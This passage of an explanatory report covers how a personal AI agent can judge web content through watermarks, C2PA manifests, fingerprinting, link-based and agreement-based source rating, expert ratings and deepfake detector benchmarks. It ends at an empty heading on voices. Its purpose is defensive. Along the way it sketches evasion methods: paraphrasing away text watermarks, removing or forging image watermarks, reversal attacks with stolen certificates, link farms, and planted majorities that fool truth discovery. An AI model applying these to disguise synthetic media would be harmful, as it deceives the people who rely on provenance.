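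WaterPark, which Tamim and Khan cite, is better evidence because it is a larger study and started from a much stronger baseline. In it, moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought all ten tested methods below 30%. An agent can therefore rely much more on finding a text watermark than on not finding one.

### Watermarks in images, and fingerprints

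SynthID watermarks an image after it has been generated. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another looks for them. The method therefore doesn't depend on which generator made the image or how many choices that generator had. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way. The watermark can also carry a short code, for example to identify the generator.

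Ordinary re-encoding breaks the hash in a manifest but usually leaves a good image watermark readable. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on images marked with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They compressed images, cropped them by 10%, and imitated a screenshot by shrinking, compressing and enlarging them. Checking for both a valid manifest and a watermark sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 1,500 altered ones, which could be identified only by their watermarks. It also exposed the misleading manifests, because an image with a record of human editing still contained an AI watermark. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, but an agent on the web would need access to the detector of every major generator.

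Watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal. Young and colleagues cite attacks that removed nearly all watermarks in a 2024 contest with little visible damage, and others that broke robust watermarks just by editing the picture with an AI model. Attackers can also add a forged watermark to a real photograph. Public access to a detector makes both removal and forgery easier, because an attacker can keep changing an image until the detector's result changes. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict access to the detectors that personal agents would need.

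*Fingerprinting* calculates a short code from a coarse version of the picture and looks for similar codes in a database, without adding anything to the file. Unlike the hash in a manifest, this "soft hash" stays the same after a change of format or a small edit. An agent can use it to trace a copied picture to an earlier publication, but only if somebody registered the original. Two different pictures can share a code, and a small edit that changes the meaning may leave the code unchanged, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person compare the possible matches.

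### Microsoft's study and reversal attacks

Young and colleagues studied what happens when a company uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that the company creates and signs the file on secure servers and keeps linked databases for all three. They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator could get, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of these, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

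The watermark therefore makes it possible to verify a file that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a platform has also recompressed the picture, the hash won't match and the result counts as low confidence. A personal agent therefore probably can't reach high confidence for many pictures on social media. Because the combinations are not equally common, the 20 in 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall into the category with no usable evidence until more companies adopt C2PA.

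*Reversal attacks* make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Jessica Young gives an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. Someone wants to discredit a real photograph of a stadium in which 80% of the crowd supports the home team, so they use an AI tool to change one person in a corner. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture, and a crude validator then labels the whole photograph AI-generated. The attack requires no forged signature or software failure. A better display would show the original and mark the edited area, so the viewer can see the crowd is real.

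In the opposite attack, the attacker removes the marks from an AI image, adds a manifest that lists a camera as the source, and signs it with a stolen certificate. Only an up-to-date list of trusted signers would reveal the problem, which is why the Nikon case matters.

Because of such attacks, the study recommends that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker ones to forensic investigators. If a tool does show weaker results, the study says it should make the difference clear. The main drawback, which Young and colleagues acknowledge, is that a tool limited to high-confidence results would have nothing to show for most pictures. As signed content becomes more common, people may start to distrust everything else, including genuine footage of human rights abuses filmed without a signing camera. The researchers suggest that tools may then also have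 to show when provenance "cannot be asserted". They also accept that journalists can make good use of weak signals because they have other evidence to compare.

Golaszewski and colleagues don't discuss this recommendation, but their findings weaken its premise. If a validator accepts a revoked certificate, a forged picture signed with it appears among the few results that users have learned to trust. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, however, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, thinks industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public, although skilled attackers would still succeed. Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow its own study's advice.

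An agent is more like the journalist, since it can combine a possible fingerprint match with other evidence. But the risk returns if the agent then tells its user the picture is "verified".

### Who marks content in late 2026

Google marks all of its AI images and Gemini's text, and Adobe attaches manifests in its Creative Cloud programs. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models. Marking across the industry was much less consistent before the new legal duties. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. Models that people download and run themselves are a lasting gap, because users can switch the marking off.

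Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in 2023. Young and colleagues also list the Nikon Z6 III, the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and the Google Pixel 10 as devices with this feature. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates that support the technology, but an organisation can support it without signing its pictures.

Less is known about what platforms do with the marks. Young and colleagues report that some social media sites remove manifests on upload, and that the sites that display them do so in very different ways. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no platform that compared the manifest with the watermark. These are general observations rather than measured rates for individual platforms. A developer could measure those rates with fairly little effort by uploading signed and watermarked test pictures to each platform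 and downloading them again.

The EU now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement is part of the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

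California's AI Transparency Act works in stages. Young and colleagues gave its timetable in January 2026, while legislators were still amending it:

- **From August 2026**, AI providers must put a hidden mark in generated content, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool for detecting content from their systems.
- **From January 2027**, large platforms must look for provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users.
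- **From January 2028**, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer users the option of adding provenance data.

The public detection tools could help personal agents directly. Young and colleagues fear that the rule for platforms could lead them to display older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit. An agent that reads a platform's label should therefore check whether a signature backs it.

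### What a missing mark means

A missing mark is evidence only to the extent that the agent had reason to expect one. Suppose that half of the pictures of some kind are AI-generated, that 40% of these reach the agent with a readable watermark, and that real photographs never have one. A picture without a watermark then has a 38% chance of being AI-generated. If 90% of the AI pictures had a readable watermark, the chance would fall to 9%. The new laws may increase the share of ordinary AI-generated content that has a readable watermark.

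Watermarks will help much less with deliberate fakes. A fraudulent shop can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the watermark afterward. If hardly any of its fakes are marked, the agent learns almost nothing from a missing watermark, and the chance that an unmarked item is fake stays close to 50%. For text, the agent also has to allow for short passages, paraphrasing and models whose watermark it can't check.

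A missing manifest is normally no reason to doubt a photograph, because most cameras don't sign their pictures and many platforms remove manifests. It is stronger evidence of forgery on the site of a publisher that signs its work. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* explains that the International Press Telecommunications Council keeps a list of verified news publishers for use with C2PA. Suppose that 95% of the genuine pictures on such a publisher's own site have a valid manifest and that forged ones never do. A missing manifest then makes the odds of forgery 20 times higher, which raises a 1% probability to about 17%. That is enough to justify searching for the original, but not to conclude that the picture is forged. The same calculation doesn't apply if the agent finds the picture on social media without a manifest, because the platform may have removed it.

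## Ways of rating a source: links, agreement and expert judgement

An agent that knows who published a page still has to judge how often that publisher is right. It can look at who links to the publisher, whether other sources agree with it, or what professional raters have written about it.

### What links measure

PageRank, which Google's founders Brin and Page published in 1998, rates a page by the links that point to it. The calculation follows an imaginary reader who clicks links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it:

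PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over all pages q that link to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The reader clicks a link instead of jumping with probability d, usually 0.85. A link therefore counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

A page's score doesn't depend on whether the page is correct. People link to what they find useful, funny or outrageous, and even a link from an article that debunks a page raises that page's score. Links are also easy to make. If the sweater boutique and its magazine linked only to each other, each would score 6.7 times the minimum, which is the score of a page without incoming links. If the scammers built 100 pages that linked only to the shop, and the shop linked back to all of them, the shop would score 310 times the minimum.

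Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank in 2004 as a defence against such link farms. People first pick a set of reputable sites by hand. The imaginary reader then jumps only to those sites, so trust starts there and weakens with each further link. The shop and its 100 pages would score zero unless a page with some trust linked to one of them, though a link in a comment on a reputable forum might be enough. An honest new boutique that nobody has linked to would also score zero. TrustRank is useful against spam, but an agent that relied on it would wrongly reject many small shops.

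### Truth discovery

Truth discovery estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, from who agrees with whom. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, is one of the classic methods. It alternates between two steps:

1. Compute each claim's confidence from the trust of the sources that make it.
2. Set each source's trust to the average confidence of its claims.

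All sources start with the same trust, and the program repeats the steps until the numbers hardly change.

In the simplest version, the confidence in a claim is one minus the chance that all its sources are wrong. Suppose three pages describe the sweater. Pages A and B list the material as wool, while page C lists acrylic. Page A lists Scotland as the place it was knitted and page C lists Portugal, but page B doesn't mention the origin.

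| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "wool" (A and B) | – | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Confidence in "acrylic" (C) | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in "Scotland" (A) | – | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Confidence in "Portugal" (C) | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trust in page A | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Trust in page B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Trust in page C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the first round, Scotland and Portugal are tied, with one page supporting each. In the second round, Scotland moves ahead because page A agrees with page B about the wool, which raises the trust in everything else on page A.

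The full method also lowers confidence in a claim when trusted pages contradict it, and raises confidence when they say something similar, such as "lambswool". Because pages often copy each other, a damping factor keeps confidence from rising too fast, but it treats all pages alike, whether they copied or not. In the example, nobody has examined the sweater, and the result would be the same if page B had copied page A.

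### How much a vote should weigh

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava dealt with copying between sources in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). They first worked out how much an independent source's vote should count.

Suppose a source has accuracy A, and there are n possible false values, all equally likely. The source then gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives nA/(1 − A), which is how much the source's statement raises the odds of the value it gives against any other value. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so that votes can be added up:

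vote weight = ln(nA/(1 − A))

Suppose the sweater could have been made in any of eleven countries, so n = 10. A source with A = 0.9 has a weight of ln 90, or 4.5, and a page with A = 0.6 has a weight of ln 15, or 2.7. Two such pages that give the same answer have a combined weight of 5.4, which is more than the better source's weight. If all eleven countries were equally likely to begin with, the two pages' answer has a 69% chance of being right, and the better source's answer has a 28% chance.

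If the agent finds that one of the two pages copied the other, the copy adds no evidence. The better source then wins by 4.5 to 2.7, and its answer has a 79% chance of being right. Usually the agent can only estimate how likely it is that a page copied, so Dong and colleagues multiply each vote by the probability that the source arrived at its value independently. In this example, the better source wins once the chance of copying exceeds 34%.

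The formula gives surprisingly large weights to bad sources. With n = 10, a page that is right only 20% of the time still has a weight of 0.9, and five such pages outvote the source that is right 90% of the time. That makes sense if the five make their mistakes independently, because they would rarely all pick the same wrong country. But if one person wrote all five, they can easily give the same wrong answer and still outvote the better source. Yes-or-no questions are less vulnerable, since n is then 1 and it takes six pages with A = 0.6 to outvote one source with A = 0.9.

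### How shared errors reveal copying

Two accurate sources agree on most things because both are right, so shared true values are weak evidence of copying, and shared false values are much stronger evidence. The following table compares two pages with A = 0.6 and n = 10 when they are independent and when the second page takes 80% of its values from the first.

| For a single fact | Chance if independent | Chance if 80% copied | Effect on the odds of copying |
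|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the true value | 36% | 55% | 1.5 times higher |
| Both give the same false value | 1.6% | 32% | 20 times higher |
| They give different values | 62% | 12% | 5 times lower |

If the pages share five true values and three false ones, and differ on two, the odds of copying rise by a factor of about 2,800. Even if only 1% of page pairs involve copying, the chance that this pair does is about 97%.

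An agent comparing shops could look for the same misprint in a size table or the same wrong fibre content. But the agent needs to know which values are wrong, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the possible false values. Popular misconceptions break this assumption, because many people reach the same wrong answer without copying anyone. Two honest shops may also repeat a misprint from the manufacturer's catalogue, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence even though neither copied the other.

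### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, rated pages across a large part of the web by the correctness of their facts instead of by links. A page with few false facts counts as trustworthy.

The programs that extract these facts make mistakes. A page might correctly say that the sweater's designer lives in Leeds, and a program might record that the sweater was made there. A simple comparison would then count the program's mistake against the page. To prevent this, the researchers used a statistical model with several layers, which estimates at the same time whether the page really contains the recorded statement and whether that statement is true.

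The method estimated each source's reliability well on artificial data, where the right answers were known. It then rated 119 million web pages using 2.8 billion extracted facts, and a manual check of some of the results supported the ratings.

A personal agent can't rely on agreement between sources when only one source states a fact. Many pages name the capital of Portugal, but perhaps only a boutique's own site shows whether a sweater is in stock. An attacker could also build a good record by copying a hundred correct facts from an encyclopedia, then add one lie. A source's record helps predict whether its next claim is true only if the source has no special reason to lie about it, and a seller often has one.

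### Truth discovery among AI agents

A personal agent may also consult several AI models and let them vote. These votes have the same dependence problem, because many AI agents are variants of one model and tend to make the same mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) returns to the subject of the 2009 paper and tests truth discovery on 13 AI agents.

Six of the agents ran on Llama 3.2, with different prompts and methods, and four ran on Qwen 2.5. The other three each ran on a different model. All the agents answered the same multiple-choice questions, and every voting method used those answers. On 160 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the Llama agents were the largest group but also the weakest, getting 43% to 49% right, compared with 76% to 83% for the Qwen agents.

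Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, divides each agent's vote by the size of its group. Agents with the same base model form a group. If the base models are unknown, the method can instead group agents that often give the same answer, right or wrong. Apart from this division, the vote has essentially the same weight as in the 2009 formula, with n as the number of wrong options.

Suppose all six Llama agents choose answer A, while the four Qwen agents and one other agent choose B. A simple majority picks A by six votes to five. With BP-TD, the Llama agents share one vote, the Qwen agents share one, and the other agent has one, so B wins by two to one. The method then estimates each agent's reliability from how well its answers fit the result, and repeats the vote with the new estimates.

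The table compares methods by the share of questions they answered correctly. Dawid–Skene is a statistical model from 1979 that estimates each voter's error rate. DEPEN uses the kind of copy detection that Dong and colleagues introduced. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
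| TruthFinder | 52.5% | 55.4% | 85.8% |
| DEPEN | 57.0% | 55.6% | 86.6% |
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with the help of known answers | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU, the older methods did worse than counting votes. The Llama agents agreed with each other, so the methods rated them as reliable and gave their answers more weight in the next round. Dawid–Skene gave the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. These methods work properly when voters are independent. On artificial data with 13 independent agents, Dawid–Skene got 99.2% right, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote.

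BP-TD beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin on MMLU, but its leads on other benchmarks weren't significant, and it did worse than majority vote on TruthfulQA. On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, its lead shrank to about 3 percentage points (70.7% against 67.4%) but was still significant. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the votes, since a single round did as well as many. The repeated rounds were useful for rating the agents. On MMLU, BP-TD ranked them almost in order of their true accuracy, while Dawid–Skene tended to rank the weakest first.

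Berti-Equille then formed 713 smaller pools from the 13 agents to see when the method helps. On MMLU, the method beat majority vote in 98% of the random pools whose largest group was weaker than the rest, but lost in 84% of those whose largest group was the most accurate, because it discarded good votes. She tried two ways to identify the kind of pool from the answers alone, and neither worked.

Testing agents on a few questions with known answers worked better than any of these methods. Using 20 labelled MMLU questions to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. The agents were small open models answering multiple-choice questions, so these percentages don't carry over to web pages or to the best current models. But a personal agent would probably also learn more from checking a source's past claims against known facts than from counting how many other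 sources agree with it. Repeated answers from the same model also don't count as independent opinions.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement methods can fail badly when most sources are wrong or when one party controls them. Berti-Equille simulated this with the ARC questions by adding agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The accuracy of majority vote collapsed as soon as these agents were in the majority. BP-TD stayed about 86% accurate when it knew that the added agents shared a base model. When the agents hid this, grouping them by agreement still gave about 72% accuracy.

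Grouping by shared errors, which is closest to the copy detection of 2009, gave only about 46%. The program finds shared errors by treating the answers that are losing the vote as wrong. The false answers were winning, so the program counted them as correct and found no shared errors among the agents that gave them. Shared errors can therefore expose a few copiers among many honest sources, but not a majority of copiers.

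An attacker can easily become the majority on a narrow topic. If a shop opened last week, fifty planted reviews may be all that anyone has written about it. The agent then needs evidence of common control that doesn't depend on the pages' content, such as a shared owner, server or payment account. On such evidence, it would count the sweater boutique and its magazine as one source. The evidence plays the same role as the base model in Berti-Equille's tests.

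The opposite mistake is to treat all agreement as suspicious. If five newspapers sent their own reporters to the same event, their accounts will agree because all five are right. Discounting them would throw away good evidence, as BP-TD did with strong groups.

Agreement can also be out of date. When a shop changes its returns policy, pages that describe the old policy may outnumber the one correct page for months. An agent that counts votes but ignores dates would rate the shop's own page as unreliable.

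### Ratings by experts

Professional raters examine each source themselves, so they don't need many sources to agree. NewsGuard, an American company, has journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. Its nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. That study counts sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site, scores factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher scores are worse, and 7 or more means "low" or "very low" quality.

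An agent can't use such a score directly as the accuracy A in a vote. Some of NewsGuard's criteria concern a site's practices rather than the truth of its statements, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of what the site says is true. To convert scores into accuracies, a developer would have to check a sample of claims from sites at each score level.

According to its marketing page, *Detox Your AI*, NewsGuard has rated about 35,000 news and information sources and sells the ratings to AI companies as a continuously updated feed. That is a lot for human reviewers, but Netcraft found almost three times as many AI-generated sites impersonating brands in a single year. The reviewers also concentrate on news, so most small shops have no score. Each score applies to a web address, so it doesn't cover copies of the site at other addresses.

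*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings from several organisations and found that they mostly agree. This makes the choice of rater less important for an agent's developer, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings are right. Raters with similar training and standards may share the same blind spots, just as agents with the same base model do. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models treat news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on English-language media, so it treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

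Researchers nevertheless use expert ratings to assess the sources that AI models cite, as in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025).

### Ratings by language models

A language model could rate the many sites that no expert has reviewed. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested this in *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models*. The models agreed only moderately with human experts but much more closely with each other. The models also showed a liberal bias when rating American outlets. An agent that asked several models about a news site would therefore probably get similar answers, but their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

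In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language when rating sources. These features are a weak basis for a rating, since a scammer can imitate the style of a careful newspaper.

All of these models are old by now, and newer ones contain more information about more outlets. But that information is least useful for well-known outlets, which experts have already rated. A model's training data can't include the record of a site that went online after training ended. If the model can't search for evidence about such a site, it should say that it can't rate it.

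### The dispute over NewsGuard

Companies use ratings to keep their advertisements off unreliable sites, so ratings affect who earns money from advertising. This has drawn NewsGuard into a conflict with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition law. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* covers the conflict.

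Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. A month later, he said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard answers that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

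Neither argument settles whether the ratings are biased. If conservative outlets have lower scores on average, the raters may be unfair to them, or the outlets may publish more false stories. Complaints from both sides don't prove balance, since every outlet with a low score has a reason to complain. A better test would be to randomly sample statements from outlets on both sides, hide the outlets' names, and have people with different politics check them. If outlets with equal error rates had different NewsGuard scores, that would be good evidence of bias.

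In May 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents about its ratings, methods and customers. The agency said it was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use the same lists of sites to avoid. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson argues that the FTC did not single NewsGuard out, because the order was one of seventeen in a broad investigation, and that the company had not changed what it published because of the order.

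NewsGuard regards the order as retaliation for journalism that the US Constitution protects. By January 2026 it had handed over more than 41,000 pages of documents, and said that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. In February it sued the FTC, with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, representing it. FIRE (2026) describes the ratings as "quintessential journalistic activity".

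By then the FTC had also acted on NewsGuard's customers. It approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stop Omnicom from using its ratings. In April 2026, three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar conditions. They may not direct an advertiser's money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", among other things, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC (2026) presented this as ending collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies. The conditions do not apply to developers of AI agents, but they could reduce the income that pays for the ratings.

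The FTC then dropped its demand for documents, saying that the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the harm worse and that it still needed the preliminary injunction it had requested in February, a court order that would protect it while the case continued. The judge denied the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed.

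The latest reported step in the case was the appeal hearing in Washington on 6 October 2026. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

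## Benchmark tests of detectors for images, video, audio and text

When an agent comes across an unsigned video from an account that nobody has rated, the file may be its only evidence. It can run a passive detector, a program that looks for traces of generation or editing in the content. Current detectors are nearly perfect in some benchmark tests and no better than guessing in others. Most of the difference comes from how closely the fakes in the test resemble those the detector was trained on.

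### What detectors look for

A face-swap program generates only a face and pastes it into a real frame. The pasted area usually differs slightly from its surroundings in colour, sharpness or noise, so a detector can look for the edge where the face was blended in.

Newer generators produce the whole frame, so they leave no such edge. Most of them generate a compact code, which a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder leaves faint traces in every picture, regardless of its content. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, found signs that the detector made by their company, BitMind, relies partly on these traces. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% for 18 of 21 image generators but only 85.6% for Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. The traces can't fully explain these results, because a few other generators without such a decoder were easy to detect.

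Many generators also enlarge small grids of values into full-size pictures. This can leave a regular pattern too fine to see, but it shows up when software splits the picture into frequencies, which range from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Shrinking or compressing a picture removes fine detail first, so it may also remove the pattern.

Speech generators build a sound wave from a coarser description of the sound, which can make the high frequencies too smooth or too noisy. Most current voice detectors learn to recognise such artefacts from examples instead of following written rules.

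Machine text is statistically regular because language models tend to choose high-probability words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes several detectors that use this regularity. The simplest runs a language model over the text and averages the log probability of each token. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. A detector called Binoculars compares the results of two related models, which helps with unusual topics, where any model would give the text low probabilities. Commercial products such as GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine text.

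### Video: from face swaps to whole scenes

For years, researchers trained detectors mainly on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of face manipulations. Many of these detectors then scored above 90% AUROC on other collections of face swaps.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Miyachi and Uys report that open detectors lost 45% to 50% of the AUROC they had reached on academic benchmarks. A detector whose AUROC falls from 96% to 50% does no better than guessing. On video, the best ready-made open detector scored 63% and the best commercial service scored 79%. Retraining an open detector on part of the benchmark raised its score to 82%, so outdated training data explained much of the weakness.

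The April 2026 version of BitMind's own detector also scores 82% on those videos. But when it is set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, it catches 24% of the fakes. On images from the same benchmark, its AUROC is 92%, and it catches 58% of fakes with the same 1% limit. BitMind tested its own product, so the low figures are more credible than the high ones.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) tests detectors on videos in which the whole scene is generated. It uses 271 real clips of one person speaking, such as a politician at a podium or a guest in a studio. Gemini 2.5 described each clip from four of its frames, and seven video generators produced 2,420 fakes from these descriptions. Some fakes also started from the real clip's first frame. All clips are silent, last five seconds and have the same resolution, so a detector can't use length or format as a clue.

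Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ scored between 44% and 70% AUROC. They scored between 76% and 94% on Celeb-DF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces. Some results were worse than guessing. A detector called Effort scored 14% on clips from Grok Imagine, so in 86% of pairs of one real and one fake clip, it rated the real clip as more likely to be fake. An agent can't fix this by reversing Effort's scores, because the detector scored 69% on some clips from another generator, HunyuanVideo.

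The team then retrained the best of the nine, GenD-PE, on clips from HunyuanVideo. Its AUROC rose from 67% to 97% for Grok Imagine and from 77% to 96% for Google's Veo 3.1, but stayed at about 70% for Kling 3.0. Training on clips from a different generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average. New training data can help a lot, but it is hard to predict which data will help with which generator.

### How TwinD learns from real frames

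Two months later, a team that included two of DF26's researchers largely closed this gap. The detector that Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) present in *TwinD* learns from FaceForensics++ and from two kinds of altered copies of real frames, which they call twins:

- A *reconstruction twin* teaches the detector to find decoder traces. The training program converts a real frame into the internal code of CogVideoX, a video generator, and decodes it again. The result looks almost the same but now carries the decoder's traces. The program then restores the original pixels in a random part of the frame, up to 90% of it, so the detector learns to find traces that cover only a small area.
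- A *blob twin* teaches it to find blending edges. The program copies a real frame, changes the copy's contrast and hue, and lowers its resolution. It then blends the copy and the original inside a soft, round patch near the middle of the face.

During training, each twin appears together with the real frame it came from, and both get the same random rotation, blur and compression. The manipulation is then the only difference between them, which keeps the detector from learning a shortcut such as the type of camera.

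Removing the reconstruction twins lowered the AUROC on fully generated faces by 18 points. Removing the blob twins lowered it by 6 points on face swaps. The following table shows AUROC for TwinD and some earlier detectors in the same test:

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 | Average over 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% | 79.9% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% | 87.4% |
| LTD-UFD, for AI images in general | 66.2% | 87.6% | 61.8% |
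| TwinD | 90.4% | 95.8% | 96.3% |

LTD-UFD, which was not among the nine detectors in the DF26 study, scored 87.6%. This suggests that the new videos were detectable and that the nine detectors had mostly learned to rely on the wrong traces. But LTD-UFD did badly on many face swaps, while TwinD scored at least 90% on every dataset.

TwinD was not trained on output from any of the generators in DF26, and none of the test datasets used CogVideoX. However, the team compared five decoders and several model settings on the test datasets and used the best of each in the final version, so the 96.3% may be slightly too high. With the other four decoders, the average over 17 generators was 3 to 6 points lower, still far above GenD-PE's.

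Because AUROC doesn't specify a threshold, Yermakov and colleagues also report the *equal error rate*. This is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real items it wrongly flags. For TwinD on DF26, it is 10.8%. If 2% of the videos an agent checked were fake, only 14% of the videos flagged at that threshold would be fake. Finding the threshold also requires knowing which items are fake, and an agent on the web doesn't know that.

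In a robustness test, TwinD outperformed the five other detectors on compressed and blurred videos, two kinds of damage included in its training. Noise and downscaling reduced its performance more than that of the others, probably because they hide the fine traces left by the decoder. The test applied one kind of damage at a time, but a video that people repost several times may have all of them.

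The test also covered only accidental kinds of damage. Because TwinD's model and code are public, an attacker could keep editing a fake until it passes, and the robustness results don't show how much editing that would take.

### Hard images and commercial services

TwinD covers only faces, so it can't help assess a picture of a sweater. VendorBench-100, by Deshmukh and colleagues, includes more kinds of image manipulation, such as AI photo edits and stills from generated videos. It compares 36 systems: 5 commercial services, 7 general vision-language models and 24 open detectors. The 100 images are deliberately difficult, and 78 are at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

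| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 99% | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 84% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Gemini | Vision-language | 52% | 95% | 61% | 70% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35% | 100% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vision-language | 35% | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| DRCT | Open | 35% | 90% | 47% | 87% |
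| dima806_ai_vs_real | Open | 100% | 10% | 81% | 66% |
| Calling every image fake | – | 100% | 0% | 79% | 50% |

Accuracy is misleading here because 79 of the 100 images are fake. The open detector dima806_ai_vs_real labeled only 2 of the 21 real images as real, yet it had the third-highest accuracy of all 36 systems. TruthScan labeled no real images as fake, but its accuracy was only 49%.

Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

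MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of fakes caught, TN the number of real images accepted, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed fakes. A perfect detector scores 1. If a program calls everything fake, TN and FN are both zero, so the numerator and the score are also zero. The median score was 0.32 for commercial services, 0.20 for vision-language models and 0.06 for open detectors. The groups overlapped a lot, however, and Gemini ranked above three of the five commercial services.

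TruthScan caught only 35% of the fakes, despite its AUROC of 92%, because it scored most of them below its default threshold. An agent's developer could test the service on pictures known to be real or fake and then choose a lower threshold.

Default thresholds work especially poorly on partly edited pictures. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's detector caught only 41% to 53% of the pictures from four tools that fill in part of a real photograph, although its AUROC for these tools was 98% to 99%. Because most of each picture is real, the overall score tends to stay just under the threshold.

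With only 21 real images, one mistake changes the share of accepted images by almost 5 percentage points. Even a service with no false alarms on these images could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 13%. The ranking is therefore a rough guide to where systems fail, but is of little use for estimating how often a particular service will be wrong.

### Voices

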